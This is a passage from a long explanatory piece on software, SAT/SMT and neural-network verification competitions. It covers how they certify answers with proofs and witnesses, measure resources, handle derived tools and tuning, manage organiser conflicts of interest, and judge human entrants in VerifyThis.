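This check works only if the solver and the checker use the same notation for the model's values. The formula x × x = 2 has a solution among the real numbers, for example, but √2 cannot be written as a finite decimal or a fraction, so it needs another notation. In 2026 the divisions for non-linear arithmetic, arrays and datatypes were experimental, and the organisers had to propose new syntax for their models.

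The Unsat-Core Track is for unsatisfiable formulas, and the solver has to pick out a contradictory part. Take three assertions about mathematical integers:

> x < 0
> −x < 0
> y > 5

The first two assertions already contradict each other, so they form an unsat core. A solver that returns them has removed one assertion out of three and scores 1. Smaller cores score higher, which gives solver developers an incentive to remove too many assertions.

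To check a core, the organisers give it to main-track solvers that made no errors in the same division, and accept it if more of them return unsat than sat. A single unsat is enough if all the others run out of time. As in SV-COMP, the result depends on tools that may share a bug. An unsat core helps people find which assumptions conflict, but it is only a smaller problem with the same answer, and someone still has to show that it has no solution.

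For a time, SMT-COMP had a separate track for full proofs, the Proof Exhibition Track, which compared proof formats, checkers and solvers without naming a winner (Bobot, Bromberger and Hoenicke, 2023, *18th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2023)*). Its first edition, in 2022, produced 800 GB of output, most of it from a few combinations of solver and task. This heavily strained StarExec, the shared computing service that ran the contest, and gave little insight. For 2023, the organisers reduced the number of tasks and began discarding very large proofs. They also wrote that a scored track was not feasible because the field was still far from a common proof format.

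The 2026 contest has five tracks, none of them for proofs. The organisers do not mention a proof track in their list of changes since 2025, so they had probably dropped it before then. The most likely reasons are the lack of a common format and the storage problems. An SMT proof may combine steps about integers, arrays, machine numbers and quantifiers, and each solver justifies these steps in its own way.

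### Clause proofs in the SAT competitions

Formulas whose variables are only true or false need far fewer kinds of steps, and the SAT competitions have required proofs for years. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) illustrates the formats with a formula of eight clauses, all of which must be true:

1. a or b or not c
2. not a or not b or c
3. b or c or not d
4. not b or not c or d
5. a or c or d
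6. not a or not c or not d
7. not a or b or d
8. a or not b or not d

No assignment satisfies all eight. The proof consists of four lines, each a new clause that follows from the ones before:

> a or b
> a
> b
> (the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy)

To check the first line, the checker assumes the opposite, that a and b are both false. Clause 1 then forces c to be false and clause 3 forces d to be false, so clause 5 fails. This contradiction shows that "a or b" holds, and the checker adds it to the list. It checks "a" and "b" in the same way. For the last line, a and b are true, so clause 2 forces c to be true, clause 4 forces d to be true, and clause 6 fails. The checker never has to guess, because every step is forced. Specialists call this test reverse unit propagation (RUP).

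Solvers produce these lines with little extra work. A modern SAT solver learns a new clause whenever its search reaches a dead end, and these clauses, listed in order, form a RUP proof. According to the 2013 organisers, a solver typically needs only about ten extra lines of code to write them out. The older alternative, a resolution proof, also records which earlier clauses each step uses. This makes it fast to check, but it can be huge, and it is hard to modify a solver to produce one.

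Later formats changed RUP in two ways. One lets the solver record which clauses it has deleted, so the checker has fewer to search through. The other allows clauses that do not follow from the formula but cannot turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. For example, a solver may add clauses that define a new variable as an abbreviation for "a and b". *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) describes DRAT, which combines both changes and aims to make proofs easy for solvers to write and compact to store.

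The 2013 SAT Competition accepted proofs in three formats. Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving*, date the general proof requirement for the main track to 2016. According to *SAT Competition 2016*, an unsatisfiable task in that track counted as solved only if the solver produced a valid DRAT proof, while the other tracks accepted an answer without a proof. The 2026 main track requires a proof for each unsatisfiable answer and a model for each satisfiable one, and a solver that gives a wrong proof or model is disqualified (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*).

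A proof checker could have bugs too, so the contest uses checkers whose code researchers have proved correct with the help of a computer. SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) lists four verified systems, which take proofs in different formats. In one, VeriPB rewrites the solver's proof as a longer proof with simpler steps, and CakePB, which is formally verified, checks the result against the original formula. Because of this second check, a bug in VeriPB can cause a correct answer to be rejected but can't cause a wrong one to be accepted.

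The different formats matter because some reasoning is clumsy to express in clauses. Suppose three pigeons have to fit into two holes with at most one pigeon in each. A clause-based argument has to go through the possible placements, and for larger numbers of pigeons resolution proofs grow exponentially. With sums, the proof is one line: the pigeons need at least three places, the holes provide at most two, and 3 ≤ 2 is false. VeriPB allows this kind of step because it treats a clause such as "a or not b or c" as the inequality

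> a + (1 − b) + c ≥ 1

In *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026*, Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) recommend their proof format for solvers that count, solve equations or exploit symmetry, and see no real reason for other solvers to use it.

Requiring proofs could keep new techniques out of a competition until somebody finds a way to certify them. The SAT competition has an experimental track for solvers that use such techniques, but they have to outperform the main track's leading solvers to win an award. Certification can catch up, as it did for symmetry breaking, which skips parts of the search that are symmetric to others and was hard to justify in older proof formats. In 2026 the winner of the main track combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a symmetry-breaking tool, and solved 276 tasks under the proof requirement.

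A certificate lets others check a solver's answer about a formula, but someone still has to write the right formula. If they treat the `int` in `magnitude` as a mathematical integer, the formula will be wrong, and a solver could still supply a valid proof for it.

### What proofs cost

SAT solvers in the main track get 5,000 seconds per task. In 2025 Codel and colleagues allowed 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) to check each proof, and counted a task as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. In practice, checking takes about as long as solving. In SV-COMP, by contrast, a validator gets a third of the verifier's time or less. A clause proof records most of the solver's search, whereas an invariant can summarize a long search in one line.

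Proof size is another problem. SAT Competition (2020) reports that a few runs in 2014 produced proofs over 100 GB, the limit of the local storage, so the competition introduced a more compact binary format. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest certificates are now approaching a terabyte. It adds that in the worst case certificates must grow exponentially with the formula, unless NP and coNP, two classes of problems that most theorists consider different, are the same. It proposes an interactive proof, in which the checker questions the solver instead of reading a complete certificate.

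The pseudo-Boolean contest has a separate certified track. Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) reports that its solvers wrote more than 5 TB of proofs, but only 700 GB of this was for final answers that needed a proof. Most of the rest was wasted, because a solver has to write its proof during the search, before it is clear whether the search will finish. Each proof could take up to 100 GB, and checking could take up to 5 hours, compared with 1 hour for solving.

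The organisers wanted to run 16 solvers at a time on each of 10 machines. Each solver could have produced up to 50 MB of proof per second, for a total of 8 GB per second, which was more than the file server could take. The organisers had to write a file system that compresses proofs in memory, which used the resources of three of the 16 solvers on each machine.

Some solvers entered both with and without proofs, so the results also show how many fewer answers they give when those answers must be certified. The table counts satisfiable answers as certified because the organisers check the solution directly.

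| Solver | Problem type | Solved without writing proofs | Solved while writing proofs | Solved with a checked certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roundingsat-satsuma-MIR | Decision | 393 | 392 | 387 |
| Exact | Decision | 359 | 362 | 356 |
| roundingsat-opt | Optimisation | 321 | 318 | 317 |
| roundingsat-satsuma-opt | Optimisation | 322 | 319 | 308 |
| Exact | Optimisation | 311 | 297 | 262 |

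For most of these entries the loss is under 5%, but Exact loses 16% on optimisation problems, where the certificate has to show that a solution with the claimed value exists and that no better one does. Requiring certificates also changes the ranking. When uncertified answers count, roundingsat-satsuma-opt beats roundingsat-opt by 319 to 318, but it loses by 308 to 317 when they don't.

Local-PB won the contest's two main rankings but does not appear in the certified ones. When a solver without certificates calls a problem unsatisfiable, the organisers can only check whether another solver found a solution to it. Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) warns that such an answer "is not reliable".

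Parallel SAT solvers face a similar choice. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), from a research group in Karlsruhe, reports that the group's solver Mallob won the parallel track, which requires a model but not a proof of unsatisfiability. The group also entered a version that checks its proof as it goes, without storing it first. That version did much worse overall, but it also used a different solver internally, so checking may not account for all of the difference. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) reports a formally verified version of this checking that adds less than 20% to the running time compared with unverified checking.

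### Contests that count certified answers

In CHC-COMP, the contest for constrained Horn clauses, a proof of safety takes the form of a model. The program with the even numbers becomes three rules about an unknown condition Inv:

> Inv(0) is true
> if Inv(x) is true, so is Inv(x + 2)
> Inv(7) is false

A solver that answers "sat" has found a condition that obeys all three rules, so the program is safe. In most of the other contests, "sat" means a violation. One such condition is "x is even", so the solver's model is the loop invariant. CHC-COMP (2025) describes a script that puts the model back into the rules and uses an SMT solver to look for a case that breaks one of them. If the SMT solver answers "unsat", the model is correct.

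For the 2026 model-validation track, Bajczi (2026) told participants that a model counts only if at least one SMT solver validates it. This rule relies on the SMT solver, which could also be wrong. *PyCHC* (Becchi, Blicha and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that validates CHC results with independent SMT solvers and proof checkers, so that nobody has to accept an SMT solver's answer unchecked.

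The Confluence Competition is for tools that analyse rewriting systems, which are sets of rules for replacing one expression with another. The tools mainly try to determine whether the order of applying the rules can change the final result. The competition's *CoCo 2026 Results* (2026) includes a "reliability" ranking, which counts only the certified proofs that each tool produces. FORT-h came first and CSI second, although CSI won five of the eleven ordinary categories and FORT-h won two. Another category ranks certifiers by how many certificates they validate, which gives developers a reason to extend a certifier to techniques it does not yet cover. A contest that ranked only solvers would not reward that work.

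### Proofs about neural networks

VNN-COMP checks counterexamples but accepts "unsat" without evidence. Yet a proof for a network built from ReLUs has a simple structure. The first section used two cases to show that the tiny network keeps its label for ε = 0.2. To put that argument in a form that a program can check, one assumes a violation, h₁ ≤ h₂, and adds up inequalities until they contradict each other. Here h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, x₁ is at least 0.4 and x₂ is at least 0.1:

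| Case | Inequalities, each with its multiplier | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂, so h₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 1 × (x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂) and 2 × (0.1 ≤ x₂) | 0.2 ≤ 0 |
| x₁ < x₂, so h₂ = 0 | 1 × (x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0), 1 × (0.4 ≤ x₁) and 1 × (0.1 ≤ x₂) | 0.5 ≤ 0 |

Both sums are false, so neither case contains a violation. Such a proof consists of a tree of cases and a list of multipliers for each case at the end of a branch. A checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then multiplies and adds the inequalities in each case and looks for a contradiction. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the cases or the multipliers. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, so any ReLU property that holds in exact arithmetic has a proof of this form.

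The size of a proof depends mainly on the number of cases. A network in the ACAS Xu set has 300 ReLUs. If each case needed one eight-byte multiplier per ReLU, it would take up 2.4 kB, and a search with a million cases would produce a proof of 2.4 GB. Real verifiers also derive tighter ranges for individual neurons, and the proof has to justify only the ranges it uses. In the example, neither case uses the upper limits on x₁ and x₂, so a tool could delete them and the proof would still hold. In general, a tool can shrink a proof by working backwards from the contradictions and keeping only what they depend on.

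The verifier Marabou can write proofs of this kind for ReLU networks. Other leading tools may be close to doing the same, because α,β-CROWN also computes its bounds by choosing multipliers, which it could in principle record. But such tools get much of their speed from graphics processors and rounded arithmetic, and a checker that recalculated every sum exactly would be much slower. For the vision transformers in the contest, a proof would also have to justify the bounds on operations that are not piecewise linear, such as multiplying two variables.

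VNN-COMP's organisers aim to require proofs in the longer term. This requirement would have denied points to Marabou's unsound proofs in 2023 and to the "unsat" answers that SobolBox inferred from samples, even where no rival found a counterexample. Proofs in exact arithmetic would still not solve the rounding problem.

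## Computing limits, tool tuning and who may win

An answer earns points only if the tool finds it within the time and memory limits, so a ranking depends partly on how the organisers measure each tool's usage. They also have to decide how to treat entrants who tune their tools to the tasks, borrow other people's tools or help run the contest.

### Measuring a run

SV-COMP and SMT-COMP both use BenchExec, an open-source program from a laboratory at LMU Munich that runs other programs under fixed limits and measures the resources they use. A simple timer can miss part of the work, because many verifiers start other programs, such as SMT solvers. BenchExec puts each run into a control group, a Linux feature that adds up the processor time and memory used by a program and everything it starts.

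BenchExec also isolates runs from each other. In SMT-COMP, a solver cannot change the machine's files. BenchExec keeps whatever the solver writes in a temporary layer in memory, which counts towards the solver's memory limit, and deletes it after the run. Otherwise a solver could save something from one task and reuse it on the next, which would make its results depend on the order of the tasks.

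| | SV-COMP 2026 | SMT-COMP 2026 | VNN-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 15 minutes of processor time | 20 minutes of wall-clock time | Set by the task's proposer |
| Memory | 15 GB | About 30 GB | 61 to 256 GB, depending on the machine |
| Processors | 4 processing units | 4 cores | 8 to 64 virtual processors, with or without a graphics processor |
| Machines | Cluster at LMU Munich | The same cluster | Rented from Amazon Web Services |

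SV-COMP adds up the time on all four processing units, so a verifier that keeps them all busy uses up its 15 minutes in 3 minutes and 45 seconds. SMT-COMP limits elapsed time to 20 minutes, so a solver that uses all four cores can spend 80 minutes of processor time. Winterer and colleagues therefore also compute a sequential score, which counts an answer only if the solver used at most 20 minutes of processor time. A solver that needs 6 minutes on four cores, or 24 minutes of processor time, gets credit in the elapsed-time ranking but not in the sequential one.

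Neural network verifiers differ more in the hardware they need, because many of them run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). VNN-COMP lets each team choose among three machines that cost the same to rent: one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, one with 32 and a 24 GB GPU, and one with 8 and a 16 GB GPU. In 2026 ten of the thirteen tools, including the top eight, used the second machine. A GPU mattered less in 2025, when PyRAT came third without one.

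The VNN-COMP organisers also correct for the time a tool takes to start. They run it on tiny networks, treat its shortest run time as overhead and adjust its time limits to account for it. Kaulen and colleagues measured overheads from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. Without the correction, NNV would have had less than 6 seconds for verification on a safeNLP task with a 20-second limit.

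### Repeating a run

SV-COMP's organisers publish the tasks, witnesses, results and software versions on Zenodo, a public archive of fixed file copies. The results alone (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Results of the 15th Intl. Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP 2026)*) take up 29.5 GB. They include the tools' output and a digital fingerprint of each file, which others can use to check their copies. Entrants must offer their tools for download under a licence that allows anybody to reproduce the results. SMT-COMP entrants also upload their solvers to Zenodo, and anyone may use them for academic evaluation.

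ARCH-COMP covers systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a car with a digital controller. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026), its entrants submit a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions a computer follows to build the complete software environment. CHC-COMP (2026) gave entrants a week to confirm that nothing had gone wrong when the organiser ran their tools, and counted no reply as confirmation.

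Outsiders would find it harder to repeat VNN-COMP. CORA and NNV need the commercial program MATLAB, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use the commercial optimiser Gurobi, and PyRAT is closed source. Rounding adds to the difficulty, so for 2026 Ladner and colleagues specified the exact versions of the software that re-runs counterexamples and no longer allow any tolerance on the input. If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample refutes rival proofs. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but rivals that claimed a proof lose no points. Two contradictory answers to the same task can therefore both earn points, and the organisers accept this as a compromise.

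### What a contest costs

Most of SV-COMP's computing goes into the training phase, when teams test and repair their tools. In 2026 this phase took 53 years of processor time for verifiers and 18 for validators, compared with 9 and 8 for one complete run of each. The cluster has 168 machines with 8 processing units each, so the total of 88 years would take 24 days even if every unit were always busy. Beyer and Strejček report that a failed network switch cut off about a third of the cluster for the whole evaluation phase.

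The laboratory at LMU Munich lends the same 168 machines to SMT-COMP, whose 2025 edition took 9.98 years of processor time. If time runs short, Winterer and colleagues may divide the tasks at random into groups, run the groups in order and ignore any group they cannot finish. The results then still come from a random, though smaller, sample of the tasks.

VNN-COMP has to rent its machines. In 2026 the time limits for all the tasks totalled 147.5 hours, so thirteen tools could have used at most about 1,900 machine hours. The organisers cite the cost as a reason for publishing their evaluation platform, which teams can now use to test their tools on their own servers.

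Contests also need people to run them. Dirk Beyer organised SV-COMP alone for its first 13 years, except in 2018, when Tomáš Vojnar did. A committee has shared the work since the 2025 edition, but the contest still depends on Beyer's laboratory, which also develops BenchExec. If the laboratory withdrew, SV-COMP and SMT-COMP would have to find other machines.

### Credit for other people's tools

Someone could run the five best solvers side by side, report the first answer and beat all five without adding a new idea. Users might like such a tool, but it would take the credit from the developers who did the work.

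SV-COMP deals with this by keeping "meta verifiers" out of its rankings. Under the definition participants agreed on in 2023, a meta verifier combines at least two existing components, and for each of its results, one of the components could have computed it alone. It typically chooses a component for each task and sets its parameters. The organisers still run these tools and publish their scores. In 2026 Nacpa scored 21,627 points across all C programs, which would have put it seventh. The boundary takes some judgement, since CPAchecker also selects a strategy for each program, but it chooses among analyses within its own framework, and the organisers rank it as an ordinary verifier.

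The rankings also leave out tools whose developers did not take part that year. VeriAbsL and VeriAbs scored 14,404 and 14,056 in C.ReachSafety, while CPAchecker won with 12,866. The comparison is not exact, because the organisers let such tools submit correctness witnesses in an older format. Still, a user who wants the strongest tool should look at the full table as well as the medals.

SMT-COMP distinguishes three cases:

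- A portfolio solver runs two or more SMT solvers on the same problem. The organisers generally allow these only in the parallel track.
- A wrapper tool hands parts of a problem to other solvers. It may not call another solver on a problem in the same logic as the original.
- A derived tool extends one solver from another group, for example with a new simplification step. It may use that solver on the whole problem, but since 2026 its developers have had to publish their source code.

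Since 2026 a derived tool can win a division only if its PAR-2 score is at least 10% better than that of the solver it extends. PAR-2 adds up the time a solver spends on the tasks it solves and charges twice the time limit for each of the others:

> PAR-2 = time on solved tasks + 2 × time limit × number of unsolved tasks

Lower scores are better. With a limit of 20 minutes, each unsolved task costs 2,400 seconds. Results from SMT-COMP in 2025 show how the rule would work. In the logic of fixed-size machine numbers, Bitwuzla-MachBV narrowly beat Bitwuzla, the solver from which it derives:

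| Solver | Solved | Unsolved | Time on solved tasks | PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwuzla | 10,498 | 205 | 101,517 s | 593,517 s |
| Bitwuzla-MachBV | 10,523 | 180 | 98,711 s | 530,711 s |

The derived solver answered 25 more tasks, or 0.2%, but its PAR-2 score is 10.6% lower, enough to win under the new rule. Unsolved tasks make up most of the score, and the derived solver left 12% fewer of them. If Bitwuzla had left 5,000 tasks unsolved, a derived solver would have had to solve about 500 of them to meet the threshold. The threshold therefore requires few extra solutions when the original solver is almost perfect, although the last few tasks may also be the hardest to solve.

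Ladner and colleagues list no such restrictions in their summary of VNN-COMP's rules. For instance, they ranked SuperSimple like any other tool, although it gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, the α,β-CROWN team's library.

### Tuning

The same question of credit comes up when developers adjust their own tool to the contest. NNV's developers say that they tailor their approach to each task set, while NeuralSAT's developers advertise a tool that needs no parameter tuning and runs on all the sets as it is. In 2026, teams had a month to tune their tools between the vote on the task sets and the deadline.

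One reasonable defence of tuning is that an engineer verifying a particular network would also try several methods, and that the best result after tuning shows what the technique can achieve. But the engineer may lack the developers' knowledge of the tool and get much worse results. Konstantin Kaulen gives this as one reason for entering SuperSimple, which shows what people without expert knowledge can expect from simple methods. Tuning also favours teams with more time, and a setting that suits the contest's networks may not suit others.

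An untuned tool can do well, since NeuralSAT came second in 2025. It fell to fourth in 2026, behind PyRAT and a newcomer. Both years' reports list the same version of its code, so it seems that other tools improved while NeuralSAT stayed the same. Nobody has published a comparison of the same tools with and without tuning, which would show how much of the ranking tuning explains. Kaulen and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future contests, but the 2026 rules still let developers choose their tools' parameters.

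Organisers could run some tasks on networks that entrants have never seen. SMT-COMP's rules partly deal with borrowed tools. Someone who only changes how another group's solver selects its strategies has made a derived tool and must meet the 10% threshold. Developers can still tune their own solvers.

### Entrants who are also organisers

The people who run these contests often compete in them. Each tool registered for SV-COMP has a representative on the jury, which helps the chairs settle disputes and reviews the papers about the tools. In 2026, 12 of the 44 representatives of participating teams came from two universities, six each from the University of Freiburg and LMU Munich. Thirteen of the 17 committee members besides the chairs also represented a tool.

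Organisers and entrants also overlap at VNN-COMP. The contest's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists eleven organisers for 2026. Seven of them belong to teams that entered a tool, and those teams entered seven of the thirteen tools. Funding can create similar ties. In 2025, CEA-List, which develops PyRAT, and MathWorks, which sells MATLAB, paid the computing costs.

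Scripts calculate the scores and anyone can inspect the published results, so an organiser would find it hard to favour a tool openly. Developers have the strongest motive to find mistakes in the evaluation, and Beyer and Strejček credit developers' involvement with making fair comparisons possible. The greater risk is in decisions that need judgement, such as how to group the tasks or which evidence to require. For instance, because SV-COMP normalises its scores, splitting or merging categories can change the ranking.

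There is little sign that organisers have used this power to favour their own tools. For example, CPAchecker, from Beyer's group, lost first place in 2026 because of normalisation. In VNN-COMP 2025, the choice of zero tolerance for counterexamples put NNV ahead of nnenum and spared NeuralSAT and CORA some penalties without changing their ranks. All four tools had developers among the organisers, who published the rankings under both rules. Even so, outsiders would have had more reason to trust a decision by someone without a stake.

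SMT-COMP bars organisers with a connection to an entrant from decisions about faulty tasks and unclear rules, and the organisers disclose their interests. Two of the three organisers in 2026 develop solvers, so such decisions could fall to the third, Winterer, alone. Recusal works only if enough qualified people remain, which is difficult in a small field. Huawei went further by excluding its own employees' tools from its SV-COMP prizes, so first prize in the sponsored category went to Goblint, with 34 points, although Dartagnan had the highest score, with 71. No similar rule applied to tools from the chairs' groups, and one of these, CPAchecker, took second prize.

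### Tools that call a language model

The 2026 rules by Winterer, Ladner and their colleagues don't mention language models, and neither does Beyer and Strejček's report. SMT-COMP comes closest, because it forbids solvers to communicate with other machines over the network. This rules out calls to a hosted model, but a solver could still include a small model in its own files. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 4 GB and would fit within the memory limits of both SMT-COMP and SV-COMP. Without a GPU, however, it could generate only a few pages of text within the time limit.

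The rules also do not restrict using AI to write a tool before the competition. Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding agent, came second in VNN-COMP 2026 under the same rules as the other tools.

A language model's unreliability matters less when the contest checks its answers. If a model guesses the invariant "x is even" for a program, a validator can test the guess, and Beyer and Strejček note that witnesses allow the use of imprecise techniques such as machine learning. In categories that accept a bare "true", the organizers could not tell a correct guess from a proof. The public tasks and their expected results may also have been in the model's training data.

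A tool that relies on a hosted model would also have difficulty meeting SV-COMP's requirement that anybody be able to reproduce the results, even without a rule that names language models. The provider can change or withdraw the model at any time, and the archived tool would then no longer work as it did.

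## VerifyThis: people proving programs correct before judges

Entrants in VerifyThis are people working under a time limit, so nobody can rerun an entry the way SV-COMP reruns a tool. They also have to write the specification themselves, whereas entrants in the three tool contests receive it and only have to find the proof or the counterexample.

### Three problems in a day

Teams of one or two people compete on one day, and the organisers question them about their solutions the next day. VerifyThis describes the usual format as three 90-minute problems, though some earlier problems had limits of 45 or 60 minutes. According to VerifyThis' *Participation*, entrants in 2025 had to compete in person in Hamilton, Canada. For 2026, in Turin, the organisers also let teams take part online.

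Most entrants choose a deductive verifier, such as Dafny or Why3. The user adds a specification and hints to the program, and the tool turns these into formulas for an SMT solver. Others use a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Coq, in which the user builds the proof and the computer checks each step. A few use model checkers, which explore every state of a finite system. *VerifyThis 2015* (Huisman, Klebanov and colleagues, 2016) reprints that year's rules, which allowed entrants to modify their verifier during the contest and to use the internet, but not to search for solutions. Nobody outside the team could help.

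Ernst, Huisman and colleagues (2019) explain in *VerifyThis* that a new pair of invited organisers sets the problems and judges the solutions each year. The day usually begins with a program that works on an array, continues with a linked structure such as a tree, and ends with a program whose parts run in parallel. Each problem has steps of increasing difficulty, so that beginners can achieve something and experts still have work to do. Dross, Furia and colleagues (2020) report in *VerifyThis 2019* that they tried the problems beforehand and made one property of a tree optional because it took them nearly a day to prove.

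### One problem from prose to proof

One of the 2019 problems asks for the "left neighbour" of each position in a sequence of numbers, which is the nearest earlier position that holds a smaller value. If there is none, the answer is 0. The organisers supplied an algorithm that keeps a stack of earlier positions:

```
stack := empty
for x = 1 to n:
    while stack is not empty and s[top] >= s[x]:
        pop
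    if stack is empty: left[x] := 0
    else: left[x] := top
    push x
```

They asked for proofs of three properties, for every position i:

- Index: left[i] is smaller than i.
- Value: if left[i] is not 0, the value at left[i] is smaller than the value at i.
- Smallest: no position between left[i] and i holds a value smaller than the one at i.

Proving the Index property requires only that the stack never contains a position later than the current one. The Value property follows from the condition of the `while` loop, which stops only when the stack is empty or the position on top holds a smaller value.

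Smallest needs a much stronger loop invariant. Whenever a new round of the `for` loop starts, each position p on the stack must satisfy this condition: every value between p and the stack entry below it is at least as large as the value at p. For the lowest entry, the condition covers all values from the start of the sequence. The proof then goes as follows:

1. At the start of a round, the top of the stack is x − 1, so nothing lies between the top and x.
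2. Suppose the loop pops a position t. The value at t is at least s[x], and by the invariant so are all the values between t and the entry below it. Hence nothing between the new top and x is smaller than s[x].
3. When the loop stops, the top holds a smaller value than s[x] and nothing in between does, so the top is the left neighbour. If the stack is empty, no earlier value is smaller and 0 is correct.
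4. Pushing x restores the invariant, because every value between x and the entry below it is at least s[x].

The `while` loop must end because each round removes an entry from the stack.

### How teams prove different things

Only one of the thirteen teams in 2019 proved all three properties for sequences of any length. Four others proved just Index and Value, which even a program that always answered 0 would satisfy.

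Both teams that used Coq made such a mistake. Their programs removed the left neighbour from the stack after reading it, when they should have left it there. Neither team noticed, and one of them proved Index and Value for the faulty program. On the organisers' example, the fault changes a single answer:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
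| Correct left neighbour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Faulty program | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The faulty program has discarded position 6 by the time it reaches position 8. A proof assistant could not have detected this error, because the proofs of Index and Value were valid.

The Refiners, who won the prize for best overall team that year, made a worse error. Dross and colleagues report that the team's version implied that no value ever has a smaller one to its left. The Refiners too had proved Index and Value, but when they corrected the program after the contest, only the proof of Index still worked without manual changes.

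The team using the model checker mCRL2 proved all three properties in less than an hour without an invariant, but only for sequences of at most six numbers, each with one of four possible values. These 5,461 sequences, including the empty one, do not cover every ordering of six numbers, because six different numbers need more than four values.

Teams can also differ in the kind of property they prove. A 2015 problem had two parallel threads compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. During the contest, the VerCors team proved only that the threads had no data races, which does not guarantee a correct result. Bart Jacobs, with VeriFast, proved that the result is the greatest common divisor, but he assumed the mathematical facts about divisors that the proof relies on.

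The hardest part can be the specification. Another 2015 problem asked whether one list is a "relaxed prefix" of another, meaning that removing at most one element from the first list makes it an ordinary prefix of the second. Eleven teams submitted solutions, and the judges considered only one correct and complete. Huisman and colleagues say that several teams forgot the case where the second list is shorter, or the case where the answer is "no". The organisers' sample program, which they had warned might contain errors, also mishandles short lists. For the pattern (1, 2) and the list (1), the answer is "yes", since removing the 2 leaves a prefix, but the program reads past the end of the list and crashes.

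### What the judges assess

A proof checker can't determine whether a specification captures the problem, so VerifyThis has people judge that. In 2019 each team filled in a questionnaire about its solutions and then had a 20 to 30 minute interview. The questions covered simplifying assumptions, departures from the given algorithm, and how long the team would need to finish.

*VerifyThis 2018* (Huisman, Monahan and colleagues, 2018) lists criteria beyond correctness, completeness and elegance. These include whether the formal properties are adequate, whether the proofs depend on assumptions, and whether a reader can understand the solution without a demonstration. Others are how much manual work the tool required, how the team divided its time, and whether it used any new techniques.

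Judges can also credit unfinished work, which makes up most of what they see. Dross and colleagues collected the results of 21 problems from 2011 to 2019. For the median problem, 79% of teams submitted at least a partial solution and 14% a complete one. These are five of the problems:

| Problem | Year | At least a partial solution | Complete solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest common prefix of two parts of an array | 2012 | 100% | 73% |
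| Relaxed prefix | 2015 | 79% | 7% |
| Gap buffer, a data structure for text editors | 2018 | 91% | 36% |
| Left neighbours and the trees built from them | 2019 | 69% | 15% |
| Multiplying with a sparse matrix in parallel | 2019 | 85% | 0% |

An automatic contest would give no points to most of these teams, although some were missing only a small part of an invariant.

The contest also tests how well a person can use a tool, including how they choose to write a specification. A team can specify that a list is sorted by requiring each element to be no larger than the next, or no larger than any later one. The two statements are equivalent, but Ernst and colleagues point out that deriving the second from the first takes a separate proof by induction. A team that starts with the less convenient version can lose much of its 90 minutes.

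A tool's libraries can matter as much as its user's skill. In 2015 the Why3 team solved the sequential version of the divisor problem within 15 minutes because Why3's library already had the facts about divisors they needed. Rustan Leino, who created Dafny, struggled with the same problem because Dafny had no such library. Later that day he was the only entrant to finish a problem about linked lists. Scoring either tool on one problem would have been misleading.

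### What judgement costs

People's time limits the size of the contest. It had eleven teams in 2018 and thirteen in 2019. At the 2019 pace, interviewing the 24 teams of 2026 one after another would take 8 to 12 hours.

VerifyThis awards a few prizes and does not rank the other teams. In 2019 the organisers used no fixed scoring, because the teams had formalised the problems so differently that their solutions were hard to compare even on apparently objective criteria. They acknowledged that their own background and expectations may have biased them. Changing the organisers every year stops one group's taste from dominating, but it also means a solution that wins one year might not have won in another.

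Judges can disagree about which solutions are complete. A 2018 problem asked how many ways there are to lay a row of fifty red and black tiles if red tiles must come in blocks of at least three. Huisman and colleagues write that no team on site completed it. A year later, a table by Dross and colleagues listed 18% of solutions as complete, which is two of the eleven teams.

Comparing editions is also hard because the problems change every year, and Dross and colleagues found signs that they had become harder since the early editions. A lower share of complete solutions may therefore reflect harder problems rather than worse tools.

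As in the tool contests, some VerifyThis organisers also compete. Steering committee members can enter because an invited pair does the judging. In 2019 Marieke Huisman, a committee member and co-author of that year's report, was on a team that won one of the two prizes for a distinguished tool feature.

Ernst and colleagues suggest several ways to separate the tool's contribution from the user's. Organisers could hand out the invariants in a sealed envelope that a stuck team may open, form mixed teams on the day, or ask one team to reproduce another's solution with a different tool. For judging, Huisman and colleagues recommend a long checklist for each problem, which the judges extend during the interviews and reapply to teams they have already seen. A checklist makes judges more consistent, though they still have to decide what belongs on it.

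### Verifying part of a real system

Problems that must be solved in 90 minutes have to be small, so in August 2019 the community began a series of long-term challenges in which research groups spend months on one real system and share their results. *The PGP Key Server*, a page by VerifyThis, introduces the first subject, HAGRID, a server from which people fetch the public keys they need to send each other encrypted messages. HAGRID was already in use and had about 6,000 lines of Rust. Older key servers had serious security and data protection problems, so a verified replacement would have had practical value.

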